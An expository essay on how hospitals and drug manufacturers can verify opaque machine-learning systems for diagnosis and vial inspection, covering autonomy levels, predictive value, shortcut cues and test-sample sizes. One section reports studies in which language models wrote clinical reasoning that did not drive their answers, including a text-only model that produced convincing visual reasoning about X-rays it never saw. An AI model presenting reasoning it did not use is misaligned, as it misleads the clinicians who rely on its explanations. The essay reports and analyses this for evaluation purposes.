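# Delegating medical diagnosis and manufacturing decisions to opaque systems: how much verification is enough

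## What does it mean to hand a decision to a system that can only be checked from outside?

A system is opaque when people can observe and test its outputs but cannot follow in usable detail how it produces them from its inputs. Hospitals and factories now use such systems for decisions that trained people used to make.

A hospital might use a model to check chest scans for possible lung cancers. The model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the patient if the score is above a cut-off. On a pharmaceutical filling line, where machines put injectable medicine into glass vials, cameras might photograph each vial and another model score the pictures for cracks, loose stoppers and floating particles. An arm then pushes the rejects off the belt. Radiologists and inspectors once made these decisions. If the software's output now determines them, wholly or in part, the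 hospital or manufacturer has delegated those decisions.

Neither can defend the delegation by pointing to the model's reasoning, because nobody can lay that reasoning out. They can only check the system from outside, by judging its inputs, outputs and results. To score the outputs, they need a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth: a biopsy for the scan, a laboratory examination for the vial. Even that standard can be uncertain. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of bone marrow smears, where the diagnosis of a blood cancer depends partly on the percentage of plasma cells, and experienced specialists disagree over which cells to count.

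### How a network gets its behaviour

An older inspection program follows rules that somebody wrote, such as rejecting any vial with a dark line longer than two millimetres. The models discussed here instead get their function from training on data. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, covers such models in *Annex 22*, its 2025 draft of European rules for AI in medicine production.

A neural network, the usual choice for images, is trained roughly as follows. The network takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values, multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this layer after layer until a single score *p* is left. Developers supply thousands of labelled pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far each score is from its label. A common loss is −log *p* when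 the label is "cancer" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is not. A cancer that scores 0.4 gives a loss of about 0.9, while one that scores 0.01 gives about 4.6, so extreme wrong scores are penalised much more than borderline ones. An algorithm works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch of pictures. After enough rounds the scores agree well with the labels, without anybody having written down what a tumour looks like.

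People still choose what to do with the score. Gitau gives the example of a cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor B-cell. The software usually reports "plasma cell" and discards the rest, although a doctor would want to know about the near-tie. A developer could instead have the software return such cells as undecided, a design decision that changes the results of any later test.

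Once training ends, developers can freeze the weights. The result is a static model, one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Other models go on adjusting themselves to new data, which makes outside checking awkward, since a test result belongs to the set of weights that the testers had in front of them. PIC/S confines its draft to static models and would keep self-adapting ones, and generative AI, out of critical production steps altogether. (The European Medicines Agency has since begun to reassess those exclusions, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, and scheduled a workshop for the summer of 2026.)

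Drift is a change in a system's performance after approval. It can come from the cases, the equipment, working practices or the software, even when the model's weights are frozen. For example, the same weights can give worse answers after the lamp over a filling line dims with age or a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Why nobody can follow the route

The obstacles to checking a system from the inside vary, and so do the remedies. A vendor may keep the design, weights and training data secret to protect its business, but a contract or a regulator can force disclosure. If a ward physician or a line supervisor lacks the expertise to understand what the vendor discloses, the institution can hire someone who has it.

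Complexity is harder to get around than secrecy. The engineers who built the scan model can print out every weight and, given enough years, repeat every multiplication by hand, and still have no useful account of why one scan scored 0.81 and the next 0.34. As Durán (2025) describes the problem in *Beyond transparency*, no person or group of people can know which functions, variables and data were relevant to a given output. This kind of complexity makes a system opaque in the sense used here. A clinic with a secretive vendor may know just as little about its system, but somebody could in principle supply the missing information.

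Some tools can partly explain a system's predictions. LIME fits a small, readable model around one prediction, and heat maps colour the parts of a picture that most affected the score. An engineer might use them to discover that a vial-inspection model's rejections depend on a reflection from the conveyor. But a map of influential pixels does not explain why they mattered, and as Gitau notes, a doctor who knows which features drove a prediction does not yet know how far to trust it. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires knowledge of the inner mechanism or can rest, as Durán argues, on signs of reliability outside the algorithm.

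### How much of the decision changes hands

"Delegation" can mean anything from showing a number that a doctor may look at to letting a machine act with no one watching. Medical billing provides a usable scale. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies clinical software by the role its output has in care, regardless of the underlying technology.

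*Assistive* software, at the low end, supplies clinically relevant data without a score, classification or conclusion, so a physician has to interpret the data and write the report. *Augmentative* software turns the input into something new, such as a risk index, but doesn't interpret it. *Autonomous* software, in the AMA's sense, produces its own interpretation, and the AMA divides it into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. At Level II, the software gives notice of an action, for example through an alert, and allows a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues until a physician intervenes, and the physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions.

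The important step on this scale is from Level I to Level II, where a doctor who does nothing no longer leaves the patient untreated but lets the treatment go ahead. Autonomous operation, in the sense that outputs take effect without a person approving each one beforehand, therefore begins at Level II, even though the AMA's label already applies at Level I. Human review, where a person examines an individual output before or after it takes effect, remains possible at every level, but from Level II up, treatment can proceed without it.

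According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration outlined a comparable scale in August 2026. The scale runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the FDA considered it alongside the harm a wrong output could do.

Demand for such scales has grown quickly. The AMA's editorial panel had one AI-classified billing code in 2021 and has now accepted 43, according to *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The count covers all the classes, so it shows how much clinical software there is to bill for but gives little indication of how much of it acts alone.

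The vial line fits the same scale. The model makes recommendations if it sorts doubtful vials into a tray for an inspector. If the arm discards them and the rest go to the packing hall, the model operates autonomously, which may be the only practical arrangement on a fast line. Delegation can also vary from case to case within one system. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, an article on European data protection law, describes partly automated systems that make the medical decision themselves but ask for human input in some cases. A hospital could let the scan model clear the lowest-scoring scans and send the rest to a radiologist. No radiologist would then review the scans the model cleared, even if the hospital described the process as involving one.

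### Verification, validation and whose data

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, while validating it means showing that it serves its purpose in use. A system can meet its specification without serving its purpose. For example, a manufacturer might require a vial-inspection model to reject 99% of the cracked vials in a fixed test set, and the model might do so. If a supplier then changes the glass and the new vials shed tiny flakes, the model still meets its specification while defective vials leave the plant, because the specification doesn't cover flakes. Similarly, a scan model may match the radiologists' labels as promised, but the hospital may still not know whether the patients it flags live longer or merely undergo more biopsies.

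Machine learning engineers use "validation dataset" to mean data that help them tune a model during development, and the PIC/S glossary uses the term the same way. So a vendor who reports excellent validation results may mean only that the tuning went well.

The PIC/S draft uses "test dataset" to mean data that developers hold back and use only to estimate how the finished model performs. This separate data is needed because a network with millions of weights can fit incidental details of its training images as well as the features that matter (overfitting), so its score on those images overstates how well it will perform on new ones. Under the draft, a manufacturer may collect the test data after development ends, or set them aside before training starts and deny the developers access to them.

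Testing a model on held-back data can reveal overfitting, but not a fault that runs through all the collected data. If a hospital scans most of its suspected cancer patients on one particular machine, a network can reach low loss by responding to that machine's faint image noise. The held-back scans carry the same noise, so the test score stays high even though the model fails at a hospital without that pattern.

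External validation addresses this by testing the finished model on data from places, times or equipment that played no part in building it. For the scan model, that might mean another hospital with a different make of scanner, and for the vial model, another plant or the same plant after a change of cameras. This test is much harder to pass by luck, but the second hospital is still only one hospital. The buyer cares about performance under operating conditions, the mix of cases, equipment and users in real use, and every test set only approximates those conditions. Gitau notes that a high score certifies only agreement with a particular consensus, averaged over a particular sample, under particular imaging conditions.

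### What the scores mean

Three quantities appear in nearly all evidence about diagnostic systems. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the system performs on people whose disease status is already known. A patient with a positive result doesn't yet know whether they have the disease, so they need the positive predictive value.

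Take 10,000 patients of whom 0.5% have the disease, and an invented model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Model clears | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 4.3%, even though the model is 90% accurate. Raising the specificity to 98% cuts the false alarms to 199, but the predictive value is still only 18%. It stays low because the disease is rare. Healthy people outnumber sick ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alarms than true ones.

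If the original model were used unchanged in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, it would flag 1,800 of every 10,000 patients correctly and 800 wrongly, for a predictive value of 69%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic, which they may not. Because predictive value depends so heavily on prevalence, it means little when reported without it.

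Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse measure. A program that cleared all 10,000 patients would be 99.5% accurate but would find none of the sick ones. Gitau warns of the same effect in bone marrow smears, where plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells at first assessment. A model can score well overall by classifying the abundant cells correctly while missing the plasma cells on which the diagnosis depends.

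How bad 995 false alarms are depends on how much of the decision is delegated. If a radiologist rechecks each flagged scan, the false alarms take up reading time. If a flag automatically books a biopsy, 995 healthy people are sent for an unnecessary procedure. On the filling line, the same results would mean discarding 995 sound vials and shipping five defective ones. The manufacturer can lower the cut-off to catch those five by scrapping more sound vials, and can put a price on that trade-off. A hospital can also lower its cut-off to miss fewer cases, but it would then flag more healthy people, who may undergo unnecessary biopsies.

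### When the truth arrives

The two fields differ most in what happens after the decision. A manufacturer can often measure the product. If the vial model passes a batch, technicians can open sample vials and examine them under a microscope the same afternoon. They can also send vials with known cracks down the line and count how many the arm rejects. Some tests destroy the vial, so they can't be run on the vials that reach patients. But the manufacturer can still quickly get a reference standard for a sample it chooses.

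The hospital usually cannot find out how often the model is wrong. A patient with a flagged scan may have a biopsy within weeks, but a patient with a cleared scan goes home. If the model missed a tumour, it may be found two years later, perhaps at another hospital that never reports back, or it may never be found because the patient dies of something else. Doctors have no good grounds to biopsy thousands of apparently healthy people just to audit the software, so missed tumours, like the five in the table, are the errors least likely to be discovered. False alarms can also go unnoticed. When a flagged patient is treated without a biopsy and does well, the hospital cannot tell from the outcome whether the treatment worked or the patient never had cancer.

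Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that in October 2026 the AMA adopted the principle that clinical authority should be earned through evidence and kept through demonstrated performance. Few people on either side of the argument about opaque systems would object, but the principle leaves open how much outside checking, and what kind, is enough to hand over a particular decision, given how much of it is delegated, how serious a mistake would be, and how long a mistake could go unnoticed.

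## Can a record of accuracy justify relying on a system nobody understands?

Anyone asking how much outside checking is enough must first decide whether it can be enough by itself. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main answers. On the Validation View, a clinician may act on an opaque system's output once the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an account of why the system produced that output.

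### The argument from aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for validation in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, report it, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

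1. Doctors are justified in prescribing these drugs.
2. Their justification comes from evidence that the drugs work, because they had no explanation of how.
3. Testing can produce evidence of the same quality about an opaque diagnostic system.
4. So doctors can be justified in relying on such a system without an explanation of its outputs.

A hospital may be almost obliged, not just permitted, to use an opaque model if it is more accurate than any model people can understand. If the hospital buys a simpler model instead, it will miss some cancers it could have found. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

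The history of medicine supports giving evidence of results more weight than a plausible mechanism. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

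However, the argument applies only to the specific task the system was tested on, and it requires prospective trials that compare the system with existing care and measure patient outcomes. A good score on stored scans is therefore not enough to justify buying a model. Most opponents would accept prospective trials, but they object to the third premise, that software testing gives evidence as good as a drug trial's.

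### What a trial of a molecule supports

A lithium trial randomly assigns patients to lithium or a placebo, so the drug is the only systematic difference between the two groups. If one group does better, lithium is the likely cause. Not knowing how lithium works does little harm here, because randomisation makes other explanations unlikely.

The usual test of a diagnostic model compares its answers on stored images with the images' labels. This test lacks the protection of randomisation, so a model could score highly by detecting the tumour or something that happened to accompany it, such as the scanner noise described earlier.

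Researchers can fix this by randomising patients or clinics to care with or without the software. If patients do better with it, researchers can conclude that the software helped without knowing how it works. But that result is harder to apply elsewhere than the result of a drug trial. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, and human kidneys and brains don't change much from one decade to the next. A static model is just as constant, but its input files depend on the scanner, technician and compression setting, all of which hospitals change. The trial therefore tested the model together with those conditions. Vendors also release new versions of the software, whereas an altered drug molecule would be a new drug that needed its own test.

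Doctors also know far more about lithium than the analogy suggests. They don't know why it steadies mood, but they know that it leaves the body through the kidneys, so they can foresee trouble in a patient with kidney disease even if no trial included such patients. They know which ages and conditions the trials covered, so they can compare a patient with the people studied. But they can't tell which facts about a patient affected an opaque system's recommendation. Vendors could close part of this gap by publishing who was in the test set, but a radiologist still wouldn't know whether an old surgical clip near the lung would distort the score.

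The drug analogy only partly holds. It shows that relying on something unexplained is sometimes acceptable, but the buyer of an opaque system has more to test than the buyer of a drug.

### Computational reliabilism

Research on computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to go through, offers a more general theory of when to believe unexplained outputs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good too.

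Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask researchers to give reasons for thinking it is. They list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. They call their theory computational reliabilism.

Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. He argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using *reliability indicators*, which he sorts into three types.

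| Type of indicator | What it covers | What it could mean for the scan model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, data handling, tolerance of new conditions | Sensitivity and specificity at several hospitals |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Whether the design draws on established concepts and expert knowledge | Radiologists helped define what counts as a suspicious nodule |
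| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities | Outside groups repeated the tests and published their objections |

Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen criminal face above a randomly chosen non-criminal one. Durán reads the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity. To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about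 what guessing would give.

Although the network had found something in the photographs, Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that any given person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that their categories left out. The example is extreme, but medical labels can also mean less than they seem to. Agreement with radiologists' reports of pneumonia is weaker evidence that a model detects the disease than agreement with laboratory results.

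His favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches structured biomedical knowledge and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken antiviral defences in some patients, particularly those with damaged immune systems. The team largely accepted this limit on its use, and further laboratory work supported the proposal. The justification for using baricitinib came from this dispute as much as from the software.

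The theory has serious gaps. "True most of the time" is too weak a standard for a rare disease, since the program in the previous section that cleared all 10,000 patients was right 99.5% of the time. Philosophers have also long pressed reliabilists to specify which process they mean. Suppose a model is right on 99% of scans from scanner A, which supplies nine scans in ten, and on 59% of scans from scanner B. It is 95% reliable overall. For a patient on scanner B, the process can be described as either 95% or 59% reliable, and the definition doesn't determine which figure should guide the doctor. Durán also leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. A hospital can therefore use his theory to decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but the theory provides no threshold for how much is enough.

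Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to doctors working with software. They treat past cases in which the two together did better than either alone as one indicator among several. They concede that any such record depends on the correct answers, which are known only afterwards, so a doctor can't use it to determine whether to accept today's output.

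### When the doctor has to use the answer

Hatherley and colleagues accept that accuracy matters, but they argue that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what people do with it, and that people handle opaque advice badly. Users sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm that has performed well for a long time, particularly if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque.

A less accurate model can lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque model is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so the final decisions are right in 87.5% of cases. A readable model is right in 90%, and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so the final decisions are right in 89%. These figures assume that whether doctors follow the advice doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

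This is a good argument about advice, but it weakens as the system takes over more of the decision. At Level II of the AMA scale, treatment goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so a reluctant doctor has to act to prevent it. On the vial line, the arm discards the rejected vial whatever the inspector thinks of the model. Experiments are also needed to establish how doctors actually respond, and a later section covers them. Patients may care less about explanations than some doctors do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

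A separate objection applies even if every doctor follows the model perfectly. Patients have a right to ask why they are getting a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor who can only reply that the software is usually right has not answered them. Patients who get no reasons may refuse to believe bad news or stop a treatment when side effects begin. On the strictest version of this view, doctors may use an opaque system only if they can confirm its answer independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or if the patient is so ill that they have little to lose.

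Holm defends the more limited claim that a record of accuracy isn't enough for decisions a patient and doctor are supposed to make together. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a breast cancer patient have both breasts removed and lists the side effects. Neither she nor her doctor knows why the system ranked this operation above the alternatives, and knowing that the system is accurate doesn't help them weigh the operation against what she values. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for other decisions.

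The limit is sensible, but the patient needs to know how women like her have fared after each operation, not which pixels influenced the result. Good trials can show that without anyone examining the network's inner workings. The objection doesn't apply in manufacturing, where the system judges vials rather than people. A manufacturer whose rejects double overnight will want to know why, but only to fix the fault.

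### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that anyone has to choose between accuracy and understanding. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that simple models do about as well as deep networks when the data come as meaningful features, such as ages and laboratory values. Interpretability can improve accuracy, because developers who see how a model uses the data can process the data better and train a more accurate model. She also cites image studies in which researchers built interpretable networks that lost little accuracy. She holds that nobody should use an opaque system for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model can match it.

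A pneumonia model from 2015, which Durán also discusses, shows the kind of error a doctor can catch by reading a model. Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The hospital records showed this pattern because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. In a readable model, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the risk score and correct the model.

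Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake was using its predictions to decide who needed care. They would test the decisions based on those predictions. But such a trial would have exposed the problem by sending asthmatics home, while a doctor reading the model could have found it without putting patients at risk.

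Rudin's rule is hard to dispute for tables of laboratory values, since building a readable alternative takes little work relative to the harm a missed fault of this kind could do. The rule is less persuasive for systems that read free text and images together, because there may be no readable model of comparable ability, in which case it allows the opaque one.

### Explanations after the fact

Vendors often keep the opaque model and attach a tool that explains its outputs. Drawing on 2021 papers by Babic and co-authors and by Ghassemi and co-authors, among others, Hatherley and colleagues object that such a tool only approximates the model's computations. The doctor then has to trust both the model and the tool, and it may be unclear how faithfully the tool represents the model.

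Suppose a hospital uses a small, readable model to explain the network's answers, and the two agree on 90% of patients. For the other 10%, the small model explains an answer that the network didn't give. If the two agreed on every patient, the hospital could discard the network and use the small model instead. The small model can also mislead where the two agree. Age and years since diagnosis tend to rise together, so it may reach the network's answer from the patient's age when the network used the years since diagnosis.

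A heat map doesn't explain why a region mattered, Holm notes, so doctors tend to fill in the feature they would have considered important themselves. The map can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing. Holm reports that Ghassemi and co-authors see some value in these tools for developers but want hospitals to justify outputs through rigorous validation across diverse populations.

Holm defends inexact explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which simplifies what it describes but still explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. An explanation of a network could likewise be useful without being exact. That seems right, but physicists have tested the gas law and know at which pressures and temperatures it fails. Developers would have to test an explanation tool against its model in the same way, and its users would then be relying on outside checking again.

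### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write out steps before giving an answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning, and the steps often read like a colleague's notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary without data of its own, separates cases in which a model can't solve the problem without writing the steps from cases in which it writes them because it was trained to. The model has to use the written steps to reach its answer only in the first kind of case.

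Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by deleting steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time from answers to medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the prediction when removed, and removing a step improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The study was small and used only multiple-choice questions. It also probably understates how much the text matters, because if two steps make the same point, removing either one may change nothing even when the answer depends on that point. Even so, a doctor who reads ten steps can't assume that all ten contributed to the answer. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that the written reasoning varies between clinically similar cases, which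 makes it a poor guide to how a model will handle the next patient.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers scored the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models over 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more, which the researchers take to rule out superficial pattern-matching. The correlation shows that good diagnoses usually come with good written reasoning, but it can't show that the reasoning produced the diagnosis. A model that reached the right answer first and wrote a justification afterwards would also score well on both.

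*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small, text-only language model trained on the public part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, the model used cues in the wording and structure of the questions to outperform every other model on questions held out from training, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote the same sort of visual reasoning as models that do receive the images, so a reader could not have told from its explanations that it had seen none.

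### Right answers from the wrong cue

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, devised a test that does detect this. They gave several systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with an X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct. If a system answers "yes" to "Is there fluid around the lung?" because the X-ray shows fluid, it should answer "no" when the new X-ray shows none.

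One system answered "yes" whatever the image. Another changed its answers, but the changes didn't follow the correct label. Four used the images, but kept about half of their originally correct answers after the images were swapped. If one of those four had a hypothetical score of 70%, only about 35% of its answers would have been both correct and responsive to the swap. A medical model that received only the questions scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the systems that had the X-rays.

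Lotfinia and colleagues didn't need to examine the system's internal workings. Testers can check a system from the outside by deliberately changing its input. This partly serves the same purpose as randomisation in a drug trial, because it separates the disease from whatever usually accompanies it. However, testers must first suspect the right cue that the system may be relying on instead of the disease.

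A chest drain is an easily overlooked cue that models can use to identify a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it. Doctors insert the drain as treatment, and it shows up on later X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for finding such shortcuts, lists chest drains among the signals that models have used in place of the collapsed lung. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 positive scans show a drain, and that a model finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the 20 without one. Its sensitivity is a respectable 84% overall but only 40% among untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

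An auditor who has the model's weights as well as its outputs has a better chance of discovering the drain, because they can compute which regions of an image raise the score and see that those regions follow the tube. This works best for cues that are separate from the disease. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that COVID-19 detectors could rely on text markers and image borders. Even if a heat map can't justify a diagnosis, it can reveal that a model relies on such cues by highlighting, for example, the text in the corner of an image.

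Access to the training data and its records can matter as much as access to the weights. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly, which an auditor could find using a list of scanners and labels. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports that the developers of a retinal screening model found images of the same patients in both the training and test data. After they split the data again by patient, the AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.931 to 0.623, partly because the mix of cases had changed. A hospital that received only the original scores could not have discovered the overlap.

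Deeper access doesn't make the model understandable, and it can produce false alarms. Auditors may be able to recover a patient's sex from the network's internal values even when the network doesn't use it for the diagnosis, so they still need to change the suspected cue and see whether the diagnosis changes. In practice, a buyer needs enough access to find suspicious cues and enough control over the inputs to test them.

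### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of validation can point out that doctors don't understand their own judgements either. Zerilli and co-authors, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and make up reasons afterwards. A radiologist who thinks a shadow "looks wrong" may be unable to explain why, but hospitals still rely on her judgement.

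In some respects, software is easier to check than a doctor. A tester can run 10,000 scans through a static model overnight, then repeat one scan with a single detail altered, without fatigue or memory of the first scan affecting the result. Opacity alone therefore doesn't justify banning a system. Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful objection to such a ban, but maintain that interpretable systems may still have advantages.

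The same score can be evidence of different abilities. When a radiologist does well on an X-ray exam, her examiners conclude that she can read X-rays, because they know that people answer such questions by looking at the picture. The text-only model in *MIRAGE* scored higher than the radiologists, but it cannot see images, so no hospital would let it read a scan. Because software can reach correct answers in other ways, somebody has to establish, by swapping images or removing chest drains from them, that its score depends on signs of the disease. A record of accuracy can justify relying on the system only in the conditions where somebody has established this.

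If 500 hospitals install one model that misses 2% of tumours, they may all miss the same kind, whereas 500 radiologists who each miss 2% will probably miss different ones. A colleague with different training may catch what a radiologist overlooks, and can ask her to look again.

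## How many test cases does a claim of safety need?

Suppose a hospital has established that its scan model responds to tumours and not to chest drains or scanner noise. It still needs to know how often the model misses a tumour. It tests the model on 100 scans from patients with confirmed cancer, and the model flags them all. A model that misses one cancer in 50 would still flag all 100 about 13% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the model never misses.

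### What a clean run shows

Let *p* be the true error rate. If the test cases are independent of one another and represent the operating conditions, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

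*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Cases tested | Errors found | Confidence | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 0 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 628 | 2 | 95% | 1.0% |
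| 46,050 | 0 | 99% | 0.01% |

Two pilots in Utah, covered in a later section, used 250 and 100 reviewed cases. The last row is a real engineering target. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, cite one failure in 10,000 demands as a target for a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main protection system, which ran on software, had to meet a target of only one in 1,000.

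Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the error rate lies below the bound.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. After a first error, its developers will be tempted to continue to 473 cases and pass the model if it makes no more. But this gives a model with a true error rate of 1% two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to 7.6%. Testers therefore have to decide before they start how many cases to run and how many errors to allow. If the developers retrain the model to fix an error, its weights change and they have to restart the count from zero.

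### Rare diseases and small groups

Only patients who have cancer count toward a bound on the rate of missed cancers. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the hospital would have to screen about 59,800 people to find 299 of them. It would also need a reference standard for all 59,800, including those the model cleared. Showing only that the model misses no more than 10% of cancers would take 29 patients with cancer and no misses, or about 5,800 people screened.

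Using 299 confirmed cancers from an archive would avoid the screening, but an archive labels only the cancers that somebody found. If radiologists overlooked the faintest tumours, those scans are labelled healthy, and the model's miss rate on the confirmed cancers will be lower than its miss rate on all cancers.

The result from the 299 cases also applies only to the patients as a whole. If 30 of the cases came from scanner B and the system missed none of them, that is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5% on that scanner. If a tenth of patients go through scanner B, reaching a 1% bound for that scanner alone means screening about 598,000 people. The same applies to every age group, ethnic group or tumour type for which the hospital wants separate assurance.

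Testing many groups also raises the chance that an unsafe model passes in at least one of them by luck. Suppose the model misses 1% of cancers in each of ten groups, and the hospital tests 299 cancers from each. Each group has about a 5% chance of showing no misses, so there is a 40% chance that at least one group shows none. To keep that chance down to 5% across all ten, the hospital needs 528 cancers per group with no misses. Statisticians can reduce these numbers by assuming that similar groups have similar error rates, but the hospital is often running the tests to find out whether the groups are similar.

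### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Some engineering requirements are much stricter than anything a hospital would ask of a diagnosis. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

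That same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a figure by testing. Software with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long to support the figure.

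Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement may not get developers there any faster. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

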